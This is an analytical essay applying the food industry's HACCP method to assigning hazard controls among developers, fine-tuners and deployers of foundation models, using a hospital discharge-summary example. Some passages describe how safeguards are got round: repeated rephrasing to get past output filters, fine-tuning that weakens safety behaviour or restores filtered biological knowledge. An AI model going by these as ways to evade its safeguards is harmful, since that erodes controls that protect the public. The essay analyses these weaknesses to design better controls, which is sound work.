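# Assigning hazard controls to developers, fine-tuners and deployers of foundation models: a test of the food industry's critical-control-point method

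## The foundation model value chain and the food industry's method for controlling hazards

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. After the developer trains the model, other firms usually work on it too. They train it further on their own data, build it into software, and sell that software to organisations whose staff or customers use it. A hazard, something that could cause harm, can enter at any of these stages, and firms often know little about what happened at the previous stage.

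Food manufacturers, like firms that build on foundation models, have long depended on suppliers they do not control. A dairy buys milk from independent farms, and a biscuit maker buys the dairy's milk powder. Since the 1970s, the industry has controlled hazards mainly through Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a method for finding the steps in a process where a firm can stop a hazard and then monitoring those steps.

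### Who does what to a model

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, list seven kinds of actor in the foundation model value chain. Compute and cloud providers supply the machines, and data providers supply the text and images. Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI train the models. Model hubs and hosting providers, such as Hugging Face and Amazon Bedrock, make the models available. Downstream developers modify the models, distribution platforms such as app stores carry the resulting products, and businesses or consumers use them. One firm can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models and also runs a store for applications built on them. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) divides the model's part of the chain into only three groups, those who create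 models, those who host them, and those who select and use them.

A "downstream developer" is anyone who alters another firm's model, whether by further training (fine-tuning) or by scaffolding, which means adding programs that structure the model's reasoning or let it act as an agent. Here, the narrower term "fine-tuner" means a firm or person that modifies someone else's model, usually by further training, and "deployer" means the organisation that puts a model, or a product built on it, into use.

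The middle of the chain is crowded because it is cheap to enter. Williams and colleagues report that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. By early 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of older ones. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 client organisations to over 18,000 during 2023.

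Suppose a developer releases a general-purpose language model, and a medical-software firm fine-tunes it on old hospital records to draft discharge summaries. These letters tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which drugs to continue. A hospital buys the product for its doctors to use on the wards, and the summaries sometimes leave out a drug allergy. The fault might lie in the original model, the records used for fine-tuning, the code that feeds patient notes to the model, or a ward routine that lets doctors sign summaries without reading them.

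### What each firm can see and change

Much depends on how the developer releases the model. Under hosted access, customers use the model on servers run by the developer or a cloud provider, and whoever runs the servers can monitor or stop that use. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, so others can run and modify the model on their own machines.

| | Hosted access | Open weights |
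|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can monitor requests and outputs if it runs the servers; can update the model, filter outputs, suspend a customer or withdraw the model | Has no view of use on other people's machines; can publish a better version but cannot recall copies |
| Medical-software firm (fine-tuner) | Sees its own training examples and the model's outputs; can fine-tune only as far as the host allows | Can inspect and change the weights; knows about the original training only what the developer discloses |
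| Hospital (deployer) | Sees its own patients, staff and incidents; can restrict or stop its own use; cannot inspect the model | Has the same view of the wards; can insist on one fixed version and, if it runs the model itself, log every request |

When a cloud provider runs the servers, it has at least some of the power to monitor use and cut off access. A model hub has less power because it can take down a file but can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

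*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, names these degrees of access. Black-box access lets a tester send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, and white-box access adds the weights, the architecture and the full internal activations. A fourth kind, "outside-the-box" access, covers material such as training data, documentation and logs. A customer using a hosted model usually has black-box access. Open weights give white-box access but not outside-the-box access, so the medical-software firm could hold every parameter of the model and still not know which medical texts its developer had trained it on.

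Hosted access has an advantage in controlling misuse, because the host can cut off access to the model. For other hazards the balance is less clear. Williams and colleagues point out that a firm with the weights may be better placed to find and fix the risks of its own modifications than one working through a host's interface. Hosted models can also change without warning, so a hospital that has tested its summaries may later be running a different model. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions providers that substituted weaker or compressed models when their servers were overloaded, and updates in the middle of an evaluation that invalidated earlier results.

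Access to a model's weights does not make the whole product transparent either. Neumann and Singh (2026) observe in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that the software around an open model can remain opaque, and that each firm can generally see and control only the components it manages. The hospital may know exactly which model it has but know nothing about the hidden instructions that the software firm inserts before every patient's notes.

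### Why testing the finished product was not enough

If nobody can see the whole chain, the obvious remedy is to test the final product. The food industry also relied mainly on end-product testing until it had to produce food for astronauts.

In 1959 Pillsbury, an American food company, became a contractor to the US space programme and began developing cube-sized foods for astronauts. A sick astronaut would have endangered the mission, so Paul Lachance, who coordinated food for NASA, set strict limits on bacteria. Stier and Sperber (2009) recount in *Happy 50th Birthday to HACCP* that manufacturers had to test so much food to prove it safe that little was left to eat. NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone* adds that, early in the Gemini flights, Lachance's team destroyed batch after batch because of irregularities.

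The arithmetic explains the trouble. Suppose that a share *p* of a dairy's cartons is contaminated and an inspector opens *n* cartons picked at random from a large run. Each is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them are clean is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If one carton in a thousand is contaminated (*p* = 0.1%) and the inspector opens sixty, the chance of finding nothing wrong is 0.999^60, or about 94%. When that happens in a run of 100,000 cartons, about a hundred contaminated ones go to the shops with a clean test report.

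A sample of sixty cartons is reasonably good at detecting widespread contamination. If 5% of the cartons were bad, the inspector would miss the problem less than 5% of the time. To reach the same confidence when one carton in a thousand is bad, the inspector has to open nearly 3,000 cartons, which then can't be sold. These figures make sampling look better than it is, because they assume that the laboratory test never misses contamination and that the cartons are chosen at random. If all sixty come from the morning's production, for example, the inspector can't detect a fault that began at noon.

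The formula also applies to the hospital. If one summary in a thousand omits an allergy, a trial of sixty summaries will probably look perfect, but a hospital that writes a thousand a week should expect about one dangerous summary a week. AI firms have an advantage over the dairy because testing does not use up the product, so they can run many thousands of test cases. But the results apply only to the kinds of cases tested. Real patients may differ from the test records, and a person trying to misuse a model does not pick requests at random.

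### From space food to seven principles

Lachance and Howard Bauman, the microbiologist who led Pillsbury's side of the work, took their alternative from engineering. The military already used failure mode and effects analysis, a method for working out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. For a food line, they asked where a hazard could enter, how the maker could prevent or remove it there, and what the maker should measure to know that this had worked. According to *HACCP is dead*, from the Institute of Food Technologists (IFT), the team looked for an adequate control point, often irradiation, for every candidate food and excluded foods without one from flights.

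Pillsbury moved the method to its ordinary products after glass turned up in farina, a cereal fed to infants, and presented it to the industry in 1971. Deaths from botulism in canned soup that summer made regulators more receptive to it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had Pillsbury train its inspectors, and issued rules for canned food in 1973. Within a decade of a 1993 outbreak of *E. coli* poisoning, US producers of seafood, meat, poultry and juice had to use HACCP. In 2011 the Food Safety Modernization Act extended similar duties to most other food producers regulated by the FDA.

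The method's original three principles were hazard analysis, critical control points and monitoring. Pillsbury soon added critical limits and corrective actions, and expert committees added verification and records in the 1990s. The standard American text is *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997) by NACMCF, a committee that advises the US government on microbes in food. The text defines a critical control point as a step where a firm can control a hazard and must do so for the food to be safe, by preventing the hazard, eliminating it or reducing it to an acceptable level. A critical limit is the measured value that separates acceptable from unacceptable operation at that step.

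A simplified plan for pasteurised milk, using the common setting of 72 °C for 15 seconds, shows the seven principles at work:

1. **Hazard analysis.** Raw milk can carry *Salmonella*, *Listeria* and dangerous strains of *E. coli*. The dairy goes through its process step by step, asks how severe and how likely each hazard is, and decides which ones the plan must deal with.
2. **Critical control points.** The dairy picks the heating step. Chilling slows bacteria down, but heating is the kill step, the one that destroys them.
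3. **Critical limits.** Every part of the milk must stay at 72 °C or above for at least 15 seconds.
4. **Monitoring.** A thermometer reads the temperature continuously as the milk leaves the holding tube, and the speed of the pump fixes the time.
5. **Corrective action.** If the temperature drops, a valve sends the milk back to the heater. Staff find the cause and hold any milk they are unsure of.
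6. **Verification.** Staff calibrate the thermometer and try the valve. A laboratory checks samples for phosphatase, an enzyme in raw milk that proper pasteurisation destroys.
7. **Records.** The dairy keeps the temperature charts and a note of every deviation and repair.

Microbiological tests in this plan help confirm that the system as a whole is working. NACMCF considers them "seldom an effective means of monitoring" a control point because the results take too long, so the dairy monitors the temperature continuously with a thermometer. That is safe only because earlier research established what 72 °C does to the bacteria in question. The committee calls this evidence validation, meaning proof that the plan, if the dairy follows it properly, will control the hazard. Without validation, a dairy could keep flawless records of a temperature that did not kill the bacteria.

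The plan also does not cover cleaning pipes, washing hands or repairing a leaking roof, but pasteurised milk can still pick up *Listeria* from a dirty filling machine. Food firms manage these tasks through prerequisite programmes, the basic hygiene, maintenance and training on which a HACCP plan depends. Under the *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (1969), the international code last revised in 2022, good hygiene alone is enough for some businesses, and HACCP is for the significant hazards that hygiene cannot control.

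Stier and Sperber write that food safety failures in firms that use HACCP come mostly from poor hygiene, especially in equipment design and cleaning, and seldom from a defect in the HACCP system. They also warn against expecting every setting to have a kill step, which destroys the pathogens in food. A processor can pasteurise milk, but lettuce farms and family kitchens have no equally decisive step. For the hospital, the equivalent of good hygiene would be records of which model version is running, control over who can change its instructions, and training for the doctors who sign the letters.

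It is hard to say how much illness HACCP has prevented. Jenny Scott, an FDA food safety adviser quoted by NASA, notes that health authorities became better at detecting outbreaks while industry was becoming better at preventing them. From the early-to-mid 1990s to the early 2000s, the number of known *Salmonella* outbreaks generally rose, while the number of confirmed cases in them fell. Better detection could explain the rise but is unlikely to explain the fall, so prevention probably improved, though the figures don't show how much of the improvement was due to HACCP.

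### How far AI researchers have taken the idea

Nobody appears to have published a complete HACCP scheme for foundation models, with control points, critical limits and a firm responsible for each. The most direct assessment of the method for AI is in Koessler and Schuett's *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), which reviewed risk techniques from other industries to find which would suit companies trying to build AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. They excluded HACCP because it "may be too simplistic" for catastrophic risks that arise from complex interactions between events, and because it goes beyond assessing risks to treating them.

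The second reason concerns scope, and it counts in HACCP's favour when the question is which firm should hold which control. The first is more serious. Koessler and Schuett rejected failure mode and effects analysis, HACCP's ancestor, on the same ground. They preferred methods such as system-theoretic process analysis, which starts from an unwanted outcome and works back to the ways in which controls could fail to prevent it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) examines such methods for cases where people can no longer reliably check, reverse or halt the changes AI makes inside a company. A method that is too simple for a runaway research system can still be adequate for a hazard such as a missing allergy.

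Other authors have borrowed parts of the method. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a study for the Centre for Future Generations, Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. They found that in the older industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, firms must show that they meet it, and inspectors return to check. In AI they found mainly self-governance and loosely defined thresholds, though they wrote before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. In a paragraph on Japan, they describe HACCP plans as one way for firms to demonstrate safety. *AI Hazard Management* (2023) comes closer to HACCP's first principle because it builds on a list of AI hazards and traces them to stages of a system's life. For instance, it traces biased training data to data collection or preparation. Williams and colleagues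 include chemicals and food among their case studies, as industries that use controls upstream to prevent misuse and contamination downstream.

Neumann and Singh raise a further difficulty. They argue that an AI supply chain is often more like a blended soup than a salad, because no one can pick out the ingredient that made it taste bad. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply. The moment of stress ends up as a formal report, even though every component may have worked properly.

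HACCP partly addresses this problem because it can control a hazard in an ingredient before the ingredient is mixed with others. The dairy, for example, heats the milk before anyone blends it with anything. That works for a hazard that is already in the ingredient when it leaves the supplier. When the harm comes from the combination, the developer has no earlier step at which to catch it, so whoever does the combining must control the hazard. In the hospital example, that is first of all the medical-software firm, which joins the model to the patient's notes.

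## How to decide where a control belongs and who should hold it

In the hospital example, the medical-software firm has to control any fault that first arises when it connects the model to a patient's notes. Most hazards are harder to assign because several firms could control them at different stages. If each firm expects the next one to act, the hazard goes uncontrolled. Food companies choose between stages by answering a short series of questions.

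### The Codex decision tree

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, offers a decision tree in its *General Principles of Food Hygiene*. New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries publishes the full text. A firm answers four questions about each significant hazard, at each step where the hazard occurs:

1. Can good hygiene and other prerequisite programmes keep the hazard to an acceptable level here? If so, the step is not a critical control point.
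2. If not, does a specific control for the hazard exist at this step? If there is none, the firm moves on to later steps.
3. If there is one, will a later step prevent the hazard, eliminate it or reduce it to an acceptable level? If so, the later step should be the critical control point.
4. If no later step will, can this one do it? If so, it is a critical control point. If not, the firm has to change the step, the process or the product.

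Suppose a tanker of raw milk arrives at the dairy, possibly carrying *Salmonella*. Farm hygiene lowers the risk, but not enough. The dairy could test each tanker and turn some away, so a control exists at this step. But the dairy will heat the milk later, so under the third question the critical control point is at the heater rather than the loading bay. If the dairy also sells some of the milk to a cheesemaker who uses it raw, the answer for that milk changes, because no later step will kill the bacteria.

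The answer also depends on the hazard. The FDA gives an example in *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HAACP)* (Federal Register, 2001), which explains its HACCP rule for juice. A treatment that kills the bacteria in apple juice does not remove patulin, a mould toxin found in damaged apples. A juice maker can kill *E. coli* by heating the juice, but it has to keep patulin out by other means, such as rejecting rotten fruit.

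A firm can rely on a later step to control a hazard only if that step actually happens. Codex tells firms to consider known unintended uses, and gives the example of a soup mix that people are supposed to cook but often stir straight into a dip. The manufacturer therefore can't rely on cooking to kill the bacteria. A model developer that relies on its customers to install a filter has the same problem. Under hosted access, the host can make the filter a condition of use or run it itself, but with open weights the developer can only recommend one.

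When two steps control a hazard only in combination, Codex treats both as critical control points. This matters for AI because the two steps may belong to different firms.

### How much reduction is enough

The tree depends on the phrase "acceptable level", and for juice US law puts a number on it. The eCFR's *Process controls*, part of the government's online edition of federal rules, requires most juice makers to achieve at least a "5 log" reduction in the most resistant dangerous microbe likely to occur in the juice. One log is a factor of ten, so a treatment of *k* logs turns *N* organisms into

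*N* × 10^−*k*.

The rule sets the share of organisms that the treatment must remove, so the number left depends on how contaminated the fruit was. A five-log reduction leaves one organism out of 100,000, or a hundred out of ten million. A batch that starts with a thousand is left with an average of 0.01, which means one survivor in every hundred such batches.

NACMCF, the advisory committee behind the standard American text on HACCP, recommended the five-log figure. It estimated how much *E. coli* might typically occur in juice and added a hundredfold safety margin, which accounts for two of the five logs. It also considered a worst case, fruit contaminated with cattle dung, and judged that five logs would be enough. Some producers asked for three logs, while other commenters wanted seven, or no tolerance for *E. coli* at all. The FDA replied that nobody can show that juice contains no *E.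 coli*, because every laboratory test has a detection limit. It also refused to lower the figure for producers who could not reach it without heat, arguing that a safety standard has to be based on safety and not on what a particular technology can achieve.

AI has no general counterpart to the five-log figure. The hospital produces about one dangerous discharge summary a week, so an automatic check that catches 99% of them, a two-log reduction, would miss one roughly every two years. The hospital should decide whether that is acceptable before it learns what the available software can do, because otherwise it will be tempted to settle for whatever it can buy.

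The FDA attached two conditions to the calculation that also apply to AI. One is that the treatment must reach the hazard. Bacteria can get inside an apple through damaged skin, or when warm fruit goes into cold water. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100,000 bacteria are inside. A wash that kills 99.999% of those on the surface leaves about one on the surface and all 1,000 inside, so the total falls only about a hundredfold, a two-log reduction. The FDA therefore requires producers to treat the juice itself. It makes an exception for citrus fruit, because it considers bacteria unlikely to get into sound oranges under normal industry conditions.

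An allergy check can have the same limit. If it compares each summary with the hospital's allergy list, but one allergy in a hundred appears only in a scanned letter, even a perfect program can't reduce missed allergies by more than two logs (a factor of 100).

The other condition is that a firm adding up several treatments must not count the same reduction twice. Two filters that each stop 99% of harmful outputs achieve a four-log reduction together if their failures are unrelated, but only a two-log reduction if the second misses everything the first missed. Filters trained on similar data may well share weaknesses, so a firm has to test them together.

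Unlike bacteria, a person who wants a harmful answer can rephrase the request and try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter, someone who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The reduction per request can therefore make a control look much stronger against deliberate misuse than it is.

### Why treatment and packaging share a building

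The juice rule also requires a processor to complete the treatment and the final packaging in a single production facility. A company can't achieve two logs of the five-log pathogen reduction at one plant and the other three at another. If it sends treated juice to a second plant for packaging, that plant normally has to repeat the full five-log treatment.

Two outbreaks influenced this decision. In July 1999, fresh orange juice contaminated with *Salmonella* caused more than 300 reported illnesses in 15 states and two Canadian provinces. Part of the juice was imported, and tests of tanker loads at the Mexican border found several types of *Salmonella*. In April 2000 the FDA learned of another outbreak from unpasteurised orange juice that included an ingredient imported in bulk, with over 140 reported cases in ten states. The agency wrote in the Federal Register only that transport "may have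 played a role", but its reasoning does not depend on certainty about either outbreak, because a five-log treatment removes only bacteria already in the juice and does not protect against later contamination.

Models can also change after treatment. A developer may train a model to behave safely, and a fine-tuner may then weaken that behavior while training the model for something else. A strict equivalent of the juice rule would require repeating the safety tests after the last firm has finished modifying the model. This would be expensive for small fine-tuners, and a few might lack the skill to do it.

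Under the FDA's *Guidance for Industry* (2003), the agency may decide not to enforce the single-facility requirement for juice concentrates and certain shelf-stable juices, which makers heat well beyond the five-log standard. To qualify, the sender and the receiver must each make transport a critical control point in their own HACCP plans and have suitable hygiene programmes and control measures. The guidance recommends that the sender inspect the empty tanker, check the record of its last load and cleaning, and fasten it with numbered seals. The receiver then compares the seal numbers with those on the shipping papers.

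A developer that passes model weights to another firm can publish a checksum, a short code computed from the file, so that the recipient can confirm it has the version the developer tested. A tanker seal offers similar assurance for juice, but it works because nobody is supposed to alter the juice on the way. A fine-tuner alters the model on purpose, so the checksum no longer matches and the earlier test results may no longer hold.

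### When no step is decisive

The tree and the juice rule are most useful where some step can control the hazard well enough. Farms and kitchens often have no such step. Sperber (2005) argued in *HACCP does not work from Farm to Table* that HACCP's success in food processing had created false expectations that it would work in every part of the chain. Most of the measures available elsewhere in the chain are prerequisite programmes, because definitive critical control points are lacking there. He wanted people to say "Farm to Table Food Safety" instead of "Farm to Table HACCP". European law makes some allowance for this problem, since Hyde, Hoflund and Pautz report in *One HACCP, Two Approaches* that the EU requires HACCP-based systems at every stage except primary production, which mainly means farming.

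Some factories have the same problem. Frank Bryan, a food safety consultant and former US public health scientist, points out in Food Safety Magazine's *Current Controversies in the Application of HACCP Systems, Part 2* (2002) that HACCP plans for raw meat and poultry may only reduce the hazards, because the process has no kill step. He proposed ending every plan with a summary of the remaining hazards, so that the maker could warn its customers and tell them what to do next. He thought this summary was important enough to be its own HACCP principle.

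Dean Cliver, the food scientist who wrote *HACCP is dead* for IFT, concludes more harshly that the method lost its force when regulators began to accept critical control points that merely reduce a hazard. He also argues that producers could use irradiation as a kill step for raw meat, and he blames campaigners and timid regulators for the absence of irradiated meat from supermarkets. Whatever the merits of irradiation, he has a point that some controls are missing because people have rejected them. Similarly, an AI developer that publishes a model's weights, perhaps for good reasons, gives up a place where it could have stopped misuse.

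US law now allows for food processes that have no critical control point, which addresses Sperber's objection. The eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice, Hazard Analysis, and Risk-Based Preventive Controls* (2015) requires controls at critical control points, if there are any, and other appropriate preventive controls. A preventive control is any reasonable measure that a knowledgeable person would use to prevent or significantly minimise a hazard. For example, cleaning a slicing machine to keep *Listeria* off cooked ham can qualify.

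This reply is sensible because a firm no longer has to pretend that a weak step is decisive. But it makes checking harder, since an inspector can compare a dairy's temperature chart with 72 °C but has a much less definite standard for judging whether a cleaning programme is "appropriate". The rule also leaves out some of the places Sperber had in mind, because it applies to food facilities that have to register with the FDA, while separate standards govern the growing of fruit and vegetables.

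### A five-part test for AI

The test below combines the Codex questions with the lessons of the juice rule. It is an original proposal and comes from no food or AI standard. A step in the making or use of an AI product is a critical control point for a given hazard if it meets all five conditions:

1. The step reduces the hazard enough, by a standard that someone set beforehand.
2. No later step can reliably do so.
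3. The firm can measure or observe a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable operation.
4. Monitoring reveals a failure in time to correct it before it causes harm.
5. The effect survives whatever later firms and users do to the product.

The first two conditions come from the tree's fourth and third questions. Codex also requires critical limits to be measurable or observable, and monitoring to be quick enough for a firm to isolate the affected product. The fifth condition generalises the single-facility requirement. The original rule requires the reduction to last through the juice's shelf life, even if customers store it somewhat badly.

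Three steps in the hospital example might control missing allergies:

| Condition | Developer trains the general model | Software firm checks each summary against the allergy list | Doctor reviews and signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces the hazard enough | Uncertain, because the developer has not seen this hospital's notes | Yes, if the list is nearly complete and trials confirm it | Only if doctors compare the summary with the record |
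| No later step reliably can | No, the software firm can check the finished text | Yes, if doctors often sign without checking | Yes, the summary then leaves the hospital |
| Measurable limit | Error rate on test cases | Every listed allergy must appear | A signature is easy to log, careful reading is not |
| Timely correction | Slow, because it needs a new model version | The program can hold the summary until someone corrects it | The doctor can correct it at once |
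| Survives later changes | Fine-tuning may weaken it | Yes, if the check runs after the last edit | Yes, if nobody edits the summary afterwards |

The software firm's check is the best candidate, but the firm should run it when the doctor signs. If the check runs before the doctor edits the summary, the doctor can delete an allergy by accident and send the letter without it. A juice maker packages juice where it treats it for much the same reason.

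The software firm also has to measure the right thing. Bryan describes kitchens that take the temperature of hot food at the bottom of the tray, next to the heat, while the food at the top is too cool. An average error rate across all summaries could mislead a hospital in the same way if most omissions concern patients with long, complicated records. Bryan also describes workers who fill in the monitoring form without taking a measurement. Signatures may likewise be poor evidence that doctors have read the summaries.

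If the check turned out to be too weak, the last option in the tree would be to change the process. The software could copy the allergy list straight from the patient's record into the letter, so the model never writes that part. The list might still be incomplete, but the model could no longer leave anything out of it.

Steps that fail the test can still be worth taking. The developer should try to make its model less prone to omissions, and doctors should read what they sign. These are preventive controls in the sense of the 2015 rule, but nobody further along the chain should treat them as proof that the hazard is gone.

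### Which firm should hold the control

The test identifies a step, and the firm that carries out that step should usually hold the control, even if another firm caused the problem. Some commenters on the juice rule objected that contamination often begins in the orchard, before the fruit reaches the processor. The FDA answered that "the source of the hazard is immaterial". Growers are not processors under the rule, so the company that makes the juice has to deal with any contamination that arrives on the fruit.

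The choice is less obvious when firms at different stages could each build an adequate control. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) suggest a principle for such cases in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, voluntary guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, written mainly for developers of the largest models. They suggest that an organisation should take on a risk-management task if it either has enough information or capability to act constructively, or the opportunity to develop that capability, or has substantially more of these than others in the value chain.

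The third criterion, opportunity, prevents a developer from avoiding responsibility for a dangerous capability by never testing for it. In the hospital example, the software firm has the strongest claim to run the allergy check because it controls the code and sees the finished summaries. But the hospital has information that the firm lacks, such as where its wards record allergies and which mistakes have already reached patients, so it should keep the allergy list accurate and report errors.

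Under this principle, several organisations can be responsible for the same control, since more than one may know enough to act. That gives some protection if one of them fails. But each may assume that another is handling it, so they still need a written agreement that names who does what.

Economists and legal scholars have a different rule, which places responsibility for an accident on the "least-cost avoider", whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The idea owes much to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who wanted accident law to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. Suppose the software firm can maintain an allergy check for its fifty hospital customers for $200,000 a year. Without the check, each hospital would spend $30,000 a year on staff to compare summaries with records, a total of $1.5 million. If the two methods work equally well, the software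 firm is the least-cost avoider.

Both approaches favour the software firm here, but they can diverge. A large developer may have more information and skill than anyone else, yet still find it expensive to solve a problem that concerns only one hospital's record system. It might get a share of the task under the Berkeley principle, but probably not under the economists' rule. Cost also helps to break ties under the Berkeley criteria.

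The economic rule is weaker where harm is very large or the responsible firm is small. It typically works through liability, assuming that a firm will take care to avoid accidents it expects to pay for. A fine-tuner with few assets can't pay for a disaster and may not take enough care to avoid one. HACCP is the safer basis for severe hazards because it requires the control before any harm occurs. If several firms are equally able to hold the control, it can then go to the one with the lowest cost, provided that firm has the money and staff to run it.

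### The objection from system safety

All of this assumes that an analyst can go through a process step by step and assign each hazard to a step. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety engineering, rejects that assumption for complex systems that rely on software. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her lessons to AI. One is that reliable components are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, because accidents can come from interactions among people, machines and organisations. Another is that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs.

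Dobbe's examples include a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road. The car's vision system was not designed to recognise crossing traffic of this kind. US investigators also found that the car's design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. Each weakness made the other more dangerous, and an analysis of the vision system alone would have missed the second.

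In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) turn Leveson's approach into a method for AI called PHASE. PHASE adapts system-theoretic process analysis, one of the techniques Koessler and Schuett preferred to HACCP. The analyst first identifies the losses to avoid, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. The analyst then looks for control actions that could be unsafe and works out how they might come about.

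One of the three case studies is a Dutch system designed to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in premature babies. Even if an audit found the model's accuracy acceptable, a baby could still come to harm because a doctor trusted or misread a wrong alert. The software's role also depends on the hospital's rules. An alert that doctors are free to ignore is advice, but if the hospital requires them to follow it, the software in effect controls part of the treatment, even though its code hasn't changed.

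PHASE could reveal at least two problems in the discharge summaries that the table above does not show. The first is that the allergy check may make doctors less careful. Suppose the check misses one omission in a hundred, and a careful doctor misses one in ten. If the two failures were independent, one omission in a thousand would get past both. But doctors who learn that the software is nearly always right may start to skim, and managers may give them more summaries to sign because the work now goes faster. If doctors come to miss nine omissions in ten, about one in 110 will get past both. This is still better than careful doctors alone, but it is nine times the rate expected from independent failures, even though the software has performed as specified.

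The second problem is that an omission can get back into the hospital's own records. A family doctor receives a summary without the allergy and updates the patient's file to match. At the next admission, the hospital imports its allergy list from that file. The automatic check then compares the new summary with a list that contains the old mistake, detects no difference and passes the summary. A diagram that traced the information out of the hospital and back would show this loop. It would also show whether family doctors who notice an omission can tell the software firm.

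These are strong reasons to look beyond single steps, but the evidence for PHASE is limited. Rismani and colleagues applied it to three systems and did not test whether it prevented more harm than a simpler method. They acknowledge that PHASE takes time and expertise, and that the results depend on what the analyst chooses to include. A small fine-tuner may be able to work through a four-question tree but not complete a full control diagram.

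System analysis is the better of the two methods for discovering how harm could arise, but somebody must still install a control, set a limit and monitor it. PHASE helps with that too, because its diagrams record who controls what. In the hospital example, the software firm can't fix the skimming because the hospital controls how many summaries a doctor must sign. Each month, the hospital could add some summaries with a deliberately omitted allergy to the doctors' queue, with a safeguard to stop them from going out, and measure the share that doctors catch. If it fell below a preset limit, the hospital would reduce the workload or bring in a second reader.

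## Dangerous capabilities and the developer's controls

A doctor with the patient's record can see that a discharge summary wrongly omits an allergy. But when a model helps someone grow a dangerous virus or break into a power company's network, the harmful answer is correct, and the person who receives it has no reason to complain. The model's ability to give that answer comes largely from training, so the developer is the first firm that can limit it.

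OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both hazards and explains how the company meets Californian and European rules for the most capable models. It defines a risk as severe if, for example, a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident.

Biological and cyber hazards respond differently to controls. Few customers need to know how to make a pathogen more contagious, so a developer can withhold that knowledge with little loss of usefulness. Programmers and network defenders routinely look for flaws in software, and intruders use the same skill. An attacker can also test attack code in minutes by running it against a copy of the target, while it may take weeks to discover that a laboratory protocol has failed.

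### Filtering the training data

A developer can act earliest by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without the material most relevant to biological weapons. Their filter flagged documents using a list of technical terms, then used a small language model to classify which of those to drop. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

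The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and no worse on unrelated tasks. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the filtered models further for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, roughly the length of two thousand books. The models substantially resisted this training, lasting more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards that developers add after training.

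The filter did not stop models from using the missing facts when O'Brien and colleagues supplied them in the prompt, as a search tool might. Similarly, rejecting rotten apples does not keep patulin out of juice if someone adds contaminated juice afterwards. An attacker who has the right scientific papers can still benefit from the model's general skill in biology. An attacker who doesn't know which papers to look for gets less help, unless the model can search for them itself.

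Models of this size are small by the standards of 2026. A much larger one might infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology left in its training data, and the experiment can't show how much. The experiment also didn't cover cyberattacks. A filter that removed everything useful to an attacker would also remove much of what a model needs to program well, so a developer that sells coding tools has little reason to try. The developer also has to choose its filter before training, so if the filter misses something important, the lasting fix is to train the model again.

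### Testing what the model can do

Because a filter may let some material through, the developer also has to find out what the trained model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, lists two relevant commitments that developers' policies share. Developers set times for testing, such as during training and before and after deployment, and they intend to test in a way that does not underestimate the model's capabilities.

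OpenAI first runs automated tests that measure proxies for a dangerous capability, and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a new level. A low score can help rule the capability out, but a high score does not prove that the model has it, so the company also relies on outside evaluators and on experts who try to elicit harmful behaviour. It still treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use.

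A developer's tests can miss dangerous capabilities because other people can train the model further. In *Deep Ignorance*, a developer that tested only the filtered model would have missed any capability that extra training on biological threats restored.

Tools can have a similar effect without changing the model. A search engine can supply knowledge that the developer filtered out, and software that coordinates many copies of a model can handle work that one copy could not finish. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) mentions that OpenAI combined 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Testing a single agent would give a poor idea of what such a team could do.

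Better prompting can mean giving a clearer instruction or simply repeating the request. Suppose testers ask a model 100 times for a working exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and it fails every time. Its true success rate could still be about 3%, because a model with that rate has a 5% chance of failing all 100 attempts (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). An intruder can repeat the request hundreds of times and keep the attempt that works. Someone trying to make a biological weapon can't identify a working protocol as easily, so repetition adds more to the cyber hazard than to the biological one.

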